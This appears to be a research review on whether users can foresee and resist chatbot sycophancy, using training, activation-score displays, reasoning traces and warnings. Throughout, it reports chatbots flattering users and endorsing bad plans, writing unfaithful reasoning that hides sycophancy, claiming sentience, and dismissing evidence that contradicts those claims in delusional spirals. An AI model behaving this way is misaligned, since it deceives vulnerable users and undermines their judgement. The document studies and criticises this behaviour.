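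Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems unlike the ones in the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52 per cent of the poor prompts, compared with 67 per cent for those who had not. When they did use a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the other pupils. Their judgements of whether the replies were correct also matched the quality of the prompts more closely.

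The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. In addition, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop dealt with incomplete answers, and Clerc and colleagues explicitly left out detecting sycophancy. Even so, the pupils had to apply what they had learned on a later day and to a new kind of problem, which most studies of training don't require.

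### The risk of blanket suspicion

Training can make people distrust a chatbot without helping them tell when they should. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru gave some high-school students a short text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. Students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52 per cent of the time, and the text did not reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary, students who read the text may also have rejected more of the correct suggestions.

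One game made people harder to persuade, but it apparently did so whether or not the persuasion was harmful. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, by Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), 274 people either watched a video on the history of AI or spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. The players chose likely next words, imitated sample answers and saw how a model learns to appeal to emotions. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, another tried to get money by any means, and the third recommended hotels.

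Playing the game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent. If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37 per cent of a trained group would be. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero. Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may build a general resistance that also makes people reject good advice. As a sign of better judgement, they point out that among people who agreed to pay, those who had played the game gave more to the charity and less to the manipulative chatbot than those who had watched the video. But this comparison leaves out everyone who refused to pay, and no real money was involved.

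Blanket suspicion can do more harm than good. If a course convinced Ruth to say 80 per cent for every session in the earlier example, her Brier score would be 0.40, worse than the 0.33 she got by trusting the chatbot. She might also dismiss its sensible question about her savings along with its flattery.

Some excess caution may be justified. The Brier score penalises a missed danger and a false alarm of the same size equally, but for someone in a crisis, missing a harmful reply could be far worse than doubting a good one. If a false alarm only leads Ruth to call a friend, it does her little harm. But a user who gets many false alarms may start to ignore them, and one who distrusts every chatbot has no reason to choose a safer one.

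### What a training session would need

A useful session would combine a lesson on what tends to bring out harmful behaviour with many scored predictions. Users could read a system prompt and the first few turns of a recorded conversation, then estimate the chance of a specific event, such as the chatbot endorsing a risky plan without mentioning its risks. After reading what happened, they would predict the next few turns, to test whether they can foresee gradual changes in the chatbot's behaviour.

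The main practical problem is time, because feedback on a handful of predictions mostly reflects chance. A perfectly calibrated person who says 70 per cent ten times will often see the event happen as few as five times or as many as nine. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used 200 judgements per session, but reading 200 long conversations at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours. Stopping each conversation at several points would produce more predictions per hour, although predictions about the same conversation are not fully independent. Training should also include a few live conversations, because flattery is easier to spot when it is aimed at someone else.

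Training should use chatbots with varied characters. In the 2026 experiment by Karny and colleagues, the role-playing character's internal scores changed more from turn to turn than the ordinary assistant's, which the researchers suggest made the character harder to judge. Some conversations should be long enough for a chatbot to become harmful after many good turns. Others should stay harmless to the end, or users will learn to expect harmful behaviour late in every conversation.

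The conversations should also resemble what people say to chatbots. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied 214 chatbots built by university educators during an AI course, and more than 17,000 messages. As the title indicates, the educators' tests did not match how end users behaved. Trainers who invent all the messages themselves could make the same mistake.

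The training material should include harmless conversations that look risky, so that users don't learn to suspect every conversation. For example, a chatbot might warmly praise a good plan or agree with a user who is right. Showing users how the same chatbot responds to a sound plan and a reckless one would teach them to look for agreement that doesn't depend on the facts.

Harmful cases should also appear in training about as often as they do in real use. Suppose 5 per cent of conversations go wrong, but trainers make half of their examples harmful to keep the session interesting. Someone who learns to say 50 per cent will score 0.25 in real use, while someone who always says 5 per cent will score under 0.05. But at a realistic rate, 100 examples would include only five harmful ones, too few to learn from. A sensible compromise is to teach recognition with many harmful examples, tell users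 clearly that these are over-represented, and then have them practise stating probabilities on a realistic mix.

The answer key should come from blind human ratings. When the raters disagree, the outcome could be the share who saw the behaviour, such as 0.6 if three out of five saw flattery. Dropping disputed cases would make the task easier than it is in real life.

The final test should take place weeks later, with a different model and no notes or display. The delay matters because, over four weeks in one study, people judged information more accurately while an AI was helping them, but their accuracy without it declined (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 2025). The model should be different because calibration training carried over poorly to some tasks in 1980. If the skill doesn't carry over to a new model, users would need retraining whenever a company replaces its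 model.

Researchers should compare the full course with two sessions of equal length, one offering practice without feedback and the other practice with feedback but no lesson, to find out which part helps. They should test people's predictions rather than ask whether they feel better informed. Xiao and colleagues note that evaluations of AI courses for educators rely largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews, but in the French study pupils' self-ratings did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. Researchers should also report miscalibration, discrimination and the rate of false alarms separately, because a Brier score could improve just because people had learned how common the problem is.

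## Do visual displays of a model's internal state help?

Showing people the model's internal scores while they chat would be simpler than training them. The most direct test is a 2026 experiment by Karny and colleagues. In it, 246 US adults predicted and then rated the behaviour of two chatbots, some with the scores on screen and some without.

### What people saw

The main part of the display was a sunburst chart, a disc of two rings. The inner ring showed categories of traits, and the outer ring showed how strongly each trait was present. Green meant desirable, red potentially harmful and grey neutral. Hovering over a segment brought up a description of the trait, a percentage and the name of its opposite.

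In the live display, a panel below the chart traced one trait through the conversation, showing each turn as a dot between two opposites, such as sycophantic and honest. Clicking a dot restored the chart for that turn and scrolled the chat to the matching message. With such a panel, Ruth could look up what she had written just before her chatbot's sycophancy score rose.

The live display also flagged sudden changes. After each turn, the software identified the trait whose score had moved most since the previous turn, made the user's message and the matching parts of the display pulse, and posted a notice of a "behavioral swing" in the chat. Karny and colleagues mention no minimum size for a swing, so the notice may have appeared even when little had changed. The notices could also miss slow drift, because a chatbot can become slightly more flattering every turn without flattery ever being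 the trait that moved most. The researchers acknowledge that the cue compared only the last two turns and suggest describing longer trends as well.

### How the experiment worked

Each participant completed two sessions in one sitting, typically taking about 35 minutes in total. In each session, they read a system prompt one sentence at a time and predicted six traits on sliders from -10 to 10. They then chatted about anything they liked for ten minutes and rated the same traits again. One session used a formal assistant instructed to always obey the user, and the other used a bold, independent character that would play any role. The order varied between participants.

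Nobody had a display in the first session. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 85 people to the static display, 80 to the live one and 81 to no display. The group without a display still saw a list of the six traits with definitions, under the heading "Traits to Monitor", so any advantage of the displays can't come just from reminding people what to look for. All three groups had also done the same practice. But only the display groups received a short lesson on reading the chart, which might have helped them a little by itself.

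### Smaller errors

In the first session, people's predictions were off by an average of 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-playing character, on scales from -1 to 1. Their ratings after the chat differed from the average scores by 0.64 and 0.69, respectively. The researchers attribute the larger errors with the character to its more changeable scores, but these were only slightly more changeable. Messages written to draw out a trait moved the character's scores by an average of 0.25 and the assistant's by 0.23.

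In the second session, people with a display made smaller errors than people without one. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, which here is the difference between the groups' average errors divided by how much errors varied within the groups. A negative number means the display reduced errors.

| What people rated | Score used for comparison | Either display against none | Live against static |
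|---|---|---|---|
| Expected behaviour, before chatting | initial | -0.49 | no clear difference |
| Observed behaviour, after chatting | initial | -0.34 | no clear difference |
| Observed behaviour, after chatting | final | -0.35 | no clear difference |
| Observed behaviour, after chatting | average | -0.36 | -0.32 |

These effects are modest. If errors follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means that about 64 per cent of people with a display did better than the average person without one, compared with 50 per cent if displays made no difference. Based on how much errors varied in the first session, this is a reduction in error of about 0.06, or just over half a point on the slider, which would reduce a typical miss from six and a half points to about six. The revised paper also gives an average error of 0.33, but that is only about half of what its other figures imply and may be a mistake.

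The evidence that the live display beat the static one is weaker. It did so on only one of four comparisons (*p* = .037), and that result would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Karny and colleagues argue that the average score is the right measure because they had asked people to judge the whole conversation. That is reasonable, but they had not preregistered the choice. The result was somewhat stronger when they adjusted for each person's first-session error (*p* = .018).

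The effects of -0.36 and -0.32 together imply an effect of about -0.5 for the live display and only about -0.2 for the static one. The static display's effect could easily be chance in groups of this size, although according to the revised paper's summary, both displays improved people's evaluations. The static display may have helped people predict the chatbot's initial scores but done little for their judgement of the conversation that followed.

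The benefit for judging whole conversations appeared mainly with the role-playing character (*p* = .024). This is encouraging for companion chatbots, which often play characters, but the finding is far from secure because it rests on comparisons between groups of about 40 people.

### Better ratings, but the same mistakes about direction

Karny and colleagues released the paper in May 2026 and a revised version in October. The revision added case studies of individual participants and a check of the system prompts by human raters. It also left out a measure that had given a disappointing result.

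That measure was whether people got the polarity of each trait right. In the first session, their ratings after the chat did so for about 52 per cent of traits, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The displays did not detectably improve this (*p* = .67). The first version reported that displays had helped people judge the strength of traits but not their polarity, but the revision omits this.

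The polarity measure has its own faults. When a score is close to zero, its direction means little, so sensible answers will often be marked wrong. The measure also compares a rating of the whole conversation with only the final score. And if the scores for kindness are sometimes wrong, as they may have been for P224's chatbot, some of the answers marked wrong were right. These are good reasons to interpret the measure carefully, or to replace it with one that ignores scores near zero, but they don't explain why the revision omits any measure of direction.

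The most likely explanation for the two results is that people with a display gave less extreme ratings, which lowers the calibration error. If Ruth expected her chatbot to be extremely honest, she might expect it to be only moderately honest after seeing the chart. Her error would shrink, but she might still not find out that the chatbot flatters her.

The main results also combine the errors on all six traits into one score, so they don't show whether the displays helped people judge toxicity and sycophancy, or mainly helped with traits such as roboticness and sophistication, which are less likely to hurt anyone.

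### Predicting with the answers in view

The largest effect, -0.49, was on predictions, but people in the display groups made those predictions with the chart beside the form. The chart showed the same initial scores that the researchers used to mark the predictions, so anyone who copied the percentages onto the sliders would have made almost no error.

Most people evidently did not do this. An effect of -0.49 suggests that their average error was still around 0.5, even with the answers on screen. Some may not have understood the chart, and others may have trusted their own reading of the system prompt more. Some may have sensibly expected the chatbot to behave differently once the conversation started. The result shows that people took some account of the chart, but not that they became better at foreseeing behaviour.

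The ratings after the chat are harder to dismiss. The researchers reply that users judging a whole conversation have no single value to copy. This is a good defence of the static display, which never showed the later scores. It is a weaker defence of the live display, because a user could click through the six traits and estimate each average by eye from the row of dots.

The polarity result supports the researchers on this point. In the second session the form appeared inside the chat area, so the live chart showing the final score for each trait was probably still visible next to it. If people had copied from the chart, they would have got nearly every direction right. They didn't, so they probably weren't merely copying, though the same result also makes the displays look less useful.

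The experiment still can't show whether people learned from the display or only relied on it, because there was no later session without it. The live display may also have changed what people said to the chatbot. Someone who sees a red segment grow might change the subject or test the chatbot with a trick question, and would then be rating a different conversation than they would have had without the display.

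The researchers have sometimes overstated the results. In MIT Media Lab's interview *3 Questions* (2026), Pat Pataranutaporn said that people who see the changing scores become "significantly better at recognizing and anticipating changes in AI behavior". But participants never had to say when or how the chatbot had changed, and they made all their predictions before it had said anything. The comparison using the final score comes closest to measuring whether people can track change, and it showed no clear advantage for the live display over the static one.

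### Confidence and trust

People without a display became 0.41 points more confident, on a seven-point scale, that they could predict the chatbot, and their trust in it rose by 0.27 points. The display groups showed no such rise in confidence. Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays limited overconfidence.

This is plausible, since a chart that contradicts someone's expectations may make them less sure of themselves. But the statistical evidence is weak. The rise in confidence only just reached significance (*p* = .046), and a significant rise in one group but not in others does not show that the groups differ. The result also fits poorly with the 2025 experiment, in which people who had seen a static chart trusted their chatbot more than those who had not.

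The researchers also asked people how well they thought they could predict negative behaviour in particular. Neither version of the paper reports the answers, so we don't know whether a display makes people more realistic about their ability to predict such behaviour.

People seemed to like both displays. Those with the live display consulted it more often and relied on it more when rating the chatbot, while those with the static display found theirs clearer. A product designer might have to choose between a chart that people understand quickly and one that updates during the conversation.

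### A display that users could check

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented an earlier system, TalkTuner, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. It showed users what a chatbot had inferred about them, which they could compare with what they already knew about themselves. The researchers trained probes on a version of Meta's Llama 2 to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. A panel beside the chat showed the best guess for each, with its certainty as a percentage. Users could also override a guess and have the chatbot answer again.

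Nineteen people tried the panel while asking for advice about a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, it was right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often for men (70 per cent) than for women (59 per cent).

Nearly half the participants discovered biased behaviour, often by changing a setting and comparing the answers. When one man set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. A woman found that she got better answers when the chatbot classified her as a man, which made her more critical of it. Ten participants linked their trust to whether the chatbot had described them correctly.

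Unlike people reading a sunburst chart, these users knew their own age and gender, so they could tell when the panel was wrong. They could also test whether a guess affected the chatbot's answers. Sometimes the panel correctly showed the model's mistaken assumption about a person. It labelled one man as female, for example, and the chatbot suggested dresses to him. Ruth has no such way to check a sycophancy score of 0.3. It would help if she could turn sycophancy down, ask about the bakery again and compare the two replies.

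The TalkTuner study provides only suggestive evidence about lay users. Most participants had a background in science or technology, and nine had doctorates. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether people became better at predicting the chatbot's behaviour. Five people found it uncomfortable to see themselves classified in the panel, and seven worried about their privacy. A display of the chatbot's own traits may avoid these problems.

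### Reading the model's reasoning

The most familiar display is the model's written reasoning, which companies often show to users in full or as a summary. Unlike an internal score, it is text the model generates, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent-looking argument each time.

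Written reasoning can hide sycophancy in the same way. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, models often go along with a user's mistaken premise even when they have the correct knowledge, then produce a plausible justification. If Ruth read the reasoning behind her chatbot's praise, she might find a sensible-looking case for the bakery and no sign that her enthusiasm had influenced the answer.

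Experiments on whether showing a model's reasoning helps readers have had mixed results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates a model's answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right. The researchers split participants into five groups of 25 and showed each group something different alongside the answers.

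| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

(The percentages for wrong answers follow from the paper's figures for accuracy and for right answers.)

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. Seeing the full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by 2, and people who saw it were as accurate overall as those who saw both sides (60 per cent). The groups were so small that differences of a few points are weak evidence. People who saw arguments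 on both sides did accept the fewest wrong answers, which is an advantage for cautious users. Ruth could get similar arguments by asking her chatbot for the best case against the bakery.

The summary barely improved accuracy (56 per cent, compared with 54 for the answer alone), and Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users such summaries. In a larger experiment, reported in *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), 559 people solved ten logic problems in the style of a law-school entrance test. Those who saw a summary of the model's reasoning did no better than those who saw only the answer, but they trusted the model more and enjoyed using it more. *Explaining Too Much?* links people's overestimation to this enjoyment rather than to trust, and suggests asking users for their own reasoning before showing them the model's.

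Readers take some account of errors in a model's reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people checked simple factual claims with a model's help. They accepted 94 per cent of answers that came with sound reasoning and 86 per cent of those whose reasoning contained an error. Accepting an answer with flawed reasoning was not necessarily a mistake, because the answer could still be correct. In one example, the reasoning placed Miami in California, but the answer correctly said that the city isn't on the West Coast.

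People accepted 96 per cent of the answers when the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence, and 84 per cent when it ended with one expressing doubt. Sun and colleagues had added these sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound. People could therefore trust a chatbot too much if it always expresses confidence.

Moral questions are closer to Ruth's situation, because she can't look up the right answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one scenario each, with a picture and a model's explanation of why it judged the behaviour acceptable or not. The researchers had altered most of the explanations to include a contradiction, an invented detail or a missing step. People noticed 69 per cent of the contradictions and 66 per cent of the inventions, but only 39 per cent of the missing steps. When there was no error, 16 per cent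 still reported one.

A missing step in a written explanation is like the missing objection in Ruth's conversation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to spell out, so 39 per cent may understate people's alertness. Confident wording made errors of all kinds harder to notice. People detected 41 per cent of errors when the explanation sounded confident and 50 per cent when it sounded tentative, but they trusted the model about equally either way.

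Trust correlated much more strongly with whether people agreed with the verdict (0.82). Those who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Agreement may have made people careless, but those who found an error may instead have come to disagree with the verdict because of it. Still, the findings give little reason to hope that Ruth would examine the reasoning closely when it supports a plan she loves.

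### Turning internal confidence into words

The best evidence that internal information can help people comes from research on factual questions. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote a model's explanations so that the wording matched its internal confidence. People then estimated the model's accuracy more realistically and got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The MIT displays did not improve people's polarity judgements in this way.

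The wording probably worked because the internal confidence was informative and people can understand a phrase like "I am not sure" without training. A chatbot could warn users about its own behaviour in equally plain words, for example by telling them that it had not objected to their plan in its last few replies. No experiment described here has tested such a warning, and it would be useful only if the measure behind it were accurate.

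### When a display misleads

A display can make users less safe if it falsely reassures them. Ruth's static chart is computed from the instruction "Be a warm, supportive friend", so it would look the same in the ninth turn as in the first. She might see the large green segment for empathy and take the chatbot's remark about her sister as a sign of understanding. The live chart would warn her only if the sycophancy score rose, and in the MIT team's tests that score hardly moved when messages invited flattery.

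False alarms are also a problem. If the chart shows red while a chatbot is responding kindly and sensibly, users may decide to ignore the chart, as P224 did, and might then ignore a correct warning later. The pulsing notices could make this worse if they appear after every turn.

Companies could also deliberately make a display misleading. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could slightly lower the sycophancy shown on the chart so that users think the chatbot's answers are more factual than they are. A provider could also mislead users without falsifying a score, by leaving out an embarrassing trait or rescaling the chart so that only extreme behaviour appears red. It might also train its model until the scores looked good, without checking that the behaviour had improved.

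Users would have trouble catching any of this, because the most widely used chatbots run on closed models. The MIT team could build its displays because Meta lets anyone download Llama and inspect its activations. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can't inspect those models' activations, so only the company could supply the scores, and it has an interest in making them look good.

Pataranutaporn told MIT Media Lab that such displays could become as common as nutrition labels. A laboratory can check a nutrition label by buying the food and measuring the sugar, but it can't check a closed model's sycophancy score unless the company grants access to the activations. Until auditors have that access, outside testers could publish a different kind of label, based on how often a chatbot flattered or harmed people in a large set of test conversations. Such a label couldn't warn Ruth in the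 ninth turn, but the company wouldn't control its contents.

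## Does foreseeing harm protect the user?

Ruth could learn from an accurate display or label that her chatbot tends to flatter people, but she would be safer only if that knowledge changed what she believes or does. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to study the effect on belief. They define delusional spiralling as growing confidence in something false over a long conversation. The user in their model reasons perfectly from what she assumes about the chatbot, so careless thinking can't explain the spiralling.

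### How agreement turns into certainty

Suppose Ruth wants to know whether her bakery plan is sound. It isn't, but she starts out 50 per cent sure that it is. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. Ruth voices an opinion. The more she believes in the plan, the more often she says it is good. At 60 per cent confidence, she says so six times in ten.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts, such as the rent on her street and the number of bakeries nearby. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of favouring the plan if the plan is sound, and a 2/5 chance if it isn't.
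3. The chatbot replies. An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the two facts, chosen at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion Ruth has just voiced, whether or not it is true.
4. Ruth revises her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that every reply is impartial.

Because she trusts the chatbot, each favourable report multiplies her odds by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5. Her even odds become 1.5 to 1, which is 60 per cent. An unfavourable report divides the odds by 1.5, so her confidence depends on how many more favourable reports she hears than unfavourable ones. A surplus of four makes her 84 per cent sure, and a surplus of eight makes her 96 per cent sure. With a surplus of twelve, her odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and she is over 99 per cent sure that a bad plan is good.

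As she grows more confident, she praises the plan more often, which gives the chatbot more chances to agree. The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular, and would have reinforced her doubts if she had started by voicing them.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from no sycophantic replies to only sycophantic replies. They counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half of conversations when every reply was. In the other half, the user typically became just as sure of the truth, with no better justification. A chatbot that made up facts at random also misled users, but less often than one that made up facts to please them.

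### Flattery with true facts

Users went wrong less often when the chatbot was limited to true facts, but they still went wrong more often as its sycophancy increased.

Even a bad plan has some true facts in its favour. An impartial chatbot would report a favourable fact 40 per cent of the time. A chatbot that searches two facts for a favourable one will find it 64 per cent of the time, since both are unfavourable 36 per cent of the time (3/5 × 3/5). With five facts, it would find one 92 per cent of the time. Ruth could check every statement, find them all correct and still be badly misled.

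An experiment on people is consistent with this. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts. Validation mostly explained why people enjoyed the conversation.

### A user who knows about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that some replies may be sycophantic. This informed user knows how the chatbot chooses such replies, but not how common they are. She works that out during the conversation from how often the chatbot agrees with her.

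A simpler case shows why this helps. Suppose Ruth knows that exactly half of the replies are sycophantic, and she has just praised her plan. If the plan is sound, all of the sycophantic replies and three in five of the impartial ones will be favourable, which is 80 per cent overall. If the plan is unsound, 70 per cent will be favourable. A favourable reply therefore multiplies the odds she gives the plan of being sound by only 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14, and it would take 35 in a row to make her 99 per cent sure. An unfavourable reply is as informative as it would be from a chatbot that was always impartial, because the sycophantic replies are never unfavourable.

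In the simulations, the informed user became falsely certain much less often than the unsuspecting one at every level of sycophancy. But when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, she still became falsely certain significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. This rate fell from 60 per cent upwards, because such constant agreement let her recognise that the chatbot was sycophantic. Moderate sycophancy is more dangerous to her because she is right to learn something from a chatbot that is often honest, but she can't tell which replies are honest, so a run of pleasing ones can still mislead her.

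The informed user did worse when the chatbot was limited to true facts than when it could invent them, though she still did better than an unsuspecting user. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect. The arithmetic supports this, because even a chatbot that always looks for a pleasing fact will fail to find one 36 per cent of the time when Ruth praises an unsound plan, and those disappointing replies make it look impartial.

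Within the model, awareness protects the user very well, and the remaining danger is small in absolute terms. Because the informed user understands how the chatbot works, her confidence is well calibrated overall. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible, she becomes 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred. With 10,000 simulations at each level, even a tiny increase is statistically significant. The researchers reply that tiny rates matter when a chatbot has so many users, quoting OpenAI's Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

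### What the model leaves out

Chandra and colleagues present their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This limit applies only to someone who has to stay in the conversation and has no other source of information. The model has one yes-or-no question, facts of equal weight and 100 compulsory rounds, whereas Ruth can close the app or ask an accountant.

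The effect of the accountant's advice depends heavily on when Ruth asks for it. Suppose the accountant judges such plans correctly nine times in ten, and says that this one is unsound. Ruth's confidence drops from 84 to 36 per cent if she has heard four more favourable reports than unfavourable ones, but only from 99 to 94 per cent if she waits until the surplus is twelve.

In other ways the model makes users look better protected than they are. Unlike Ruth, who wants the plan to be good, the simulated user has no preference. The informed user knows exactly how the chatbot selects facts, which no real user does. The model also leaves out any drift in sycophancy during a conversation.

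Tests on people give mixed support. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) develops a related model and reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a study of 1,500 people and 30 tasks, found that sycophantic advice could move people away from their first leanings when it was informative. An agreeable chatbot that also supplies useful facts may therefore do some good. The model allows for this too, because the chatbot's impartial replies pull the user towards the truth.

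### What people do once they notice

Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments, which show how some users respond to flattery they have recognised. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up tested it with weak business ideas and found that it endorsed them all. Others put the same question to a rival chatbot, or asked the question twice with a different slant to see whether the answer changed.

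Many users then tried to change the chatbot's behaviour. About 8 per cent of the discussion concerned custom instructions, such as telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning. Some users asked it what they were overlooking, and others kept their questions free of any hint of the answer they wanted. One recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of saying that bananas had made you ill and asking whether you were allergic. Ruth could likewise ask what usually decides whether a new bakery survives, without mentioning that she wants to open one.

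Other users switched to a different chatbot, stopped discussing personal matters with any chatbot, or skipped over the compliments. Skipping the compliments is probably the weakest of these defences, because if one-sided facts account for most of the persuasion, these users are still reading the part that misleads. The study didn't measure whether any of these methods worked.

Noticing the behaviour can also be painful. One user had been certain that a project would succeed, then realised that the chatbot's encouragement meant little and lost all motivation to continue. Many users didn't want the behaviour to stop. About 10 per cent of the discussion expressed positive feelings about it, slightly more than expressed serious concerns, though both figures are rough estimates from keyword counts. Some who welcomed it were dealing with trauma, had low self-esteem or had little support from others.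 Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue against removing affirmation altogether. These accounts are sincere but hard to assess, because a person can feel helped by a reply that also makes their situation worse.

### When noticing comes too late

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined much more serious cases, using the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing a delusional belief, and used an AI model to find them. The model's labels agreed with the majority of human raters on 78 per cent of a test sample, so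 the shares below are approximate.

More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and at least 50 per cent longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. People who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express romantic interest, so this doesn't prove that it kept them talking.

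Outside information didn't always end the pattern. One user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims to be sentient, and the chatbot dismissed this evidence. Ruth would run the same risk if she asked her chatbot to assess the accountant's verdict.

Suspicion didn't always protect users either. One participant told the chatbot that it was just an AI and might have lied, but decided to stay, comparing leaving to abandoning a friend after one fight. Chandra and colleagues mention two other people, known from press reports, who continued to spiral even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic.

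Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, interviewed nine people who had been through such episodes. Many had begun with practical tasks, so they had little reason to expect trouble. Some rejected their families' concerns at the time. Afterwards, one wouldn't give up chatbots because they were too useful for work, and another tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the episode.

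The people around a user may see the problem first. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm collected by a support group. Loss of insight, meaning that the user no longer recognised that something was wrong, featured in 60 per cent of reports by relatives, partners and others, but in 22 per cent of reports by users themselves. The gap may partly reflect others reporting more severe cases. But people who have lost insight would probably also rarely report losing it, and a warning that depends on their judgement would reach them when that judgement is impaired.

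None of these studies can show how common such harm is, because the participants or their families came forward themselves. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that earlier evidence had not settled whether chatbots' replies make delusions worse or whether the delusions would have worsened anyway. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversation histories from 18 affected users and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of these spirals.

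### Why a warning may not work

Banners are the best-tested way to help users foresee harm during a chat. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, banners about sycophancy lowered people's trust in the chatbot but didn't reliably reduce its influence. They also made people slightly less likely to say they would use it again, and staying away would protect them. But the experiment relied on questionnaires, so it didn't establish whether people stayed away, or whether anyone later apologised to the person they had been arguing with. Ibrahim and colleagues cite another study in which warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions.

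*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reaches the more hopeful conclusion stated in its title. Political persuasion may be easier to resist than sycophancy, because it pushes people towards someone else's view, while a sycophantic chatbot supports the view they already hold.

The informed user in the simulations did much better than people who saw a banner, probably because she could calculate how far to discount each reply. People who see a banner have to work that out for themselves. They may also not realise that the warning applies to the reply they are reading, since sycophancy is easy to miss. Most of the students studied by Bo and colleagues missed it. PsyPost reports that people tended to view sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, so some might apply the warning to the wrong chatbot.

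Others notice the agreement but don't see it as a problem. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, reports that users took a chatbot's agreement as confirmation of their opinions rather than as manipulation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that they are swayed themselves. More experience with AI might not help, since Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy influenced people regardless of how familiar they were with AI.

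A user may also believe the warning but not want to act on it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, most people chose the sycophantic AI when given a choice, because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. The banners didn't change that feeling, which may be why they had so little influence.

Finally, a warning can be accurate, believed and welcome but give people nothing useful to do, which may be why the preview in the 2025 MIT experiment didn't change designs. One of the Reddit users had health anxiety and foresaw that illness statistics would make it worse, but still asked ChatGPT for them and got them. A reply that asked why they wanted the figures would have helped, or a limit they had set in advance. Moore and colleagues similarly suggest that giving out a crisis helpline number isn't enough for everyone, because many of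 their participants went through repeated crises while chatting. They propose exploring whether trained responders could join the conversation.

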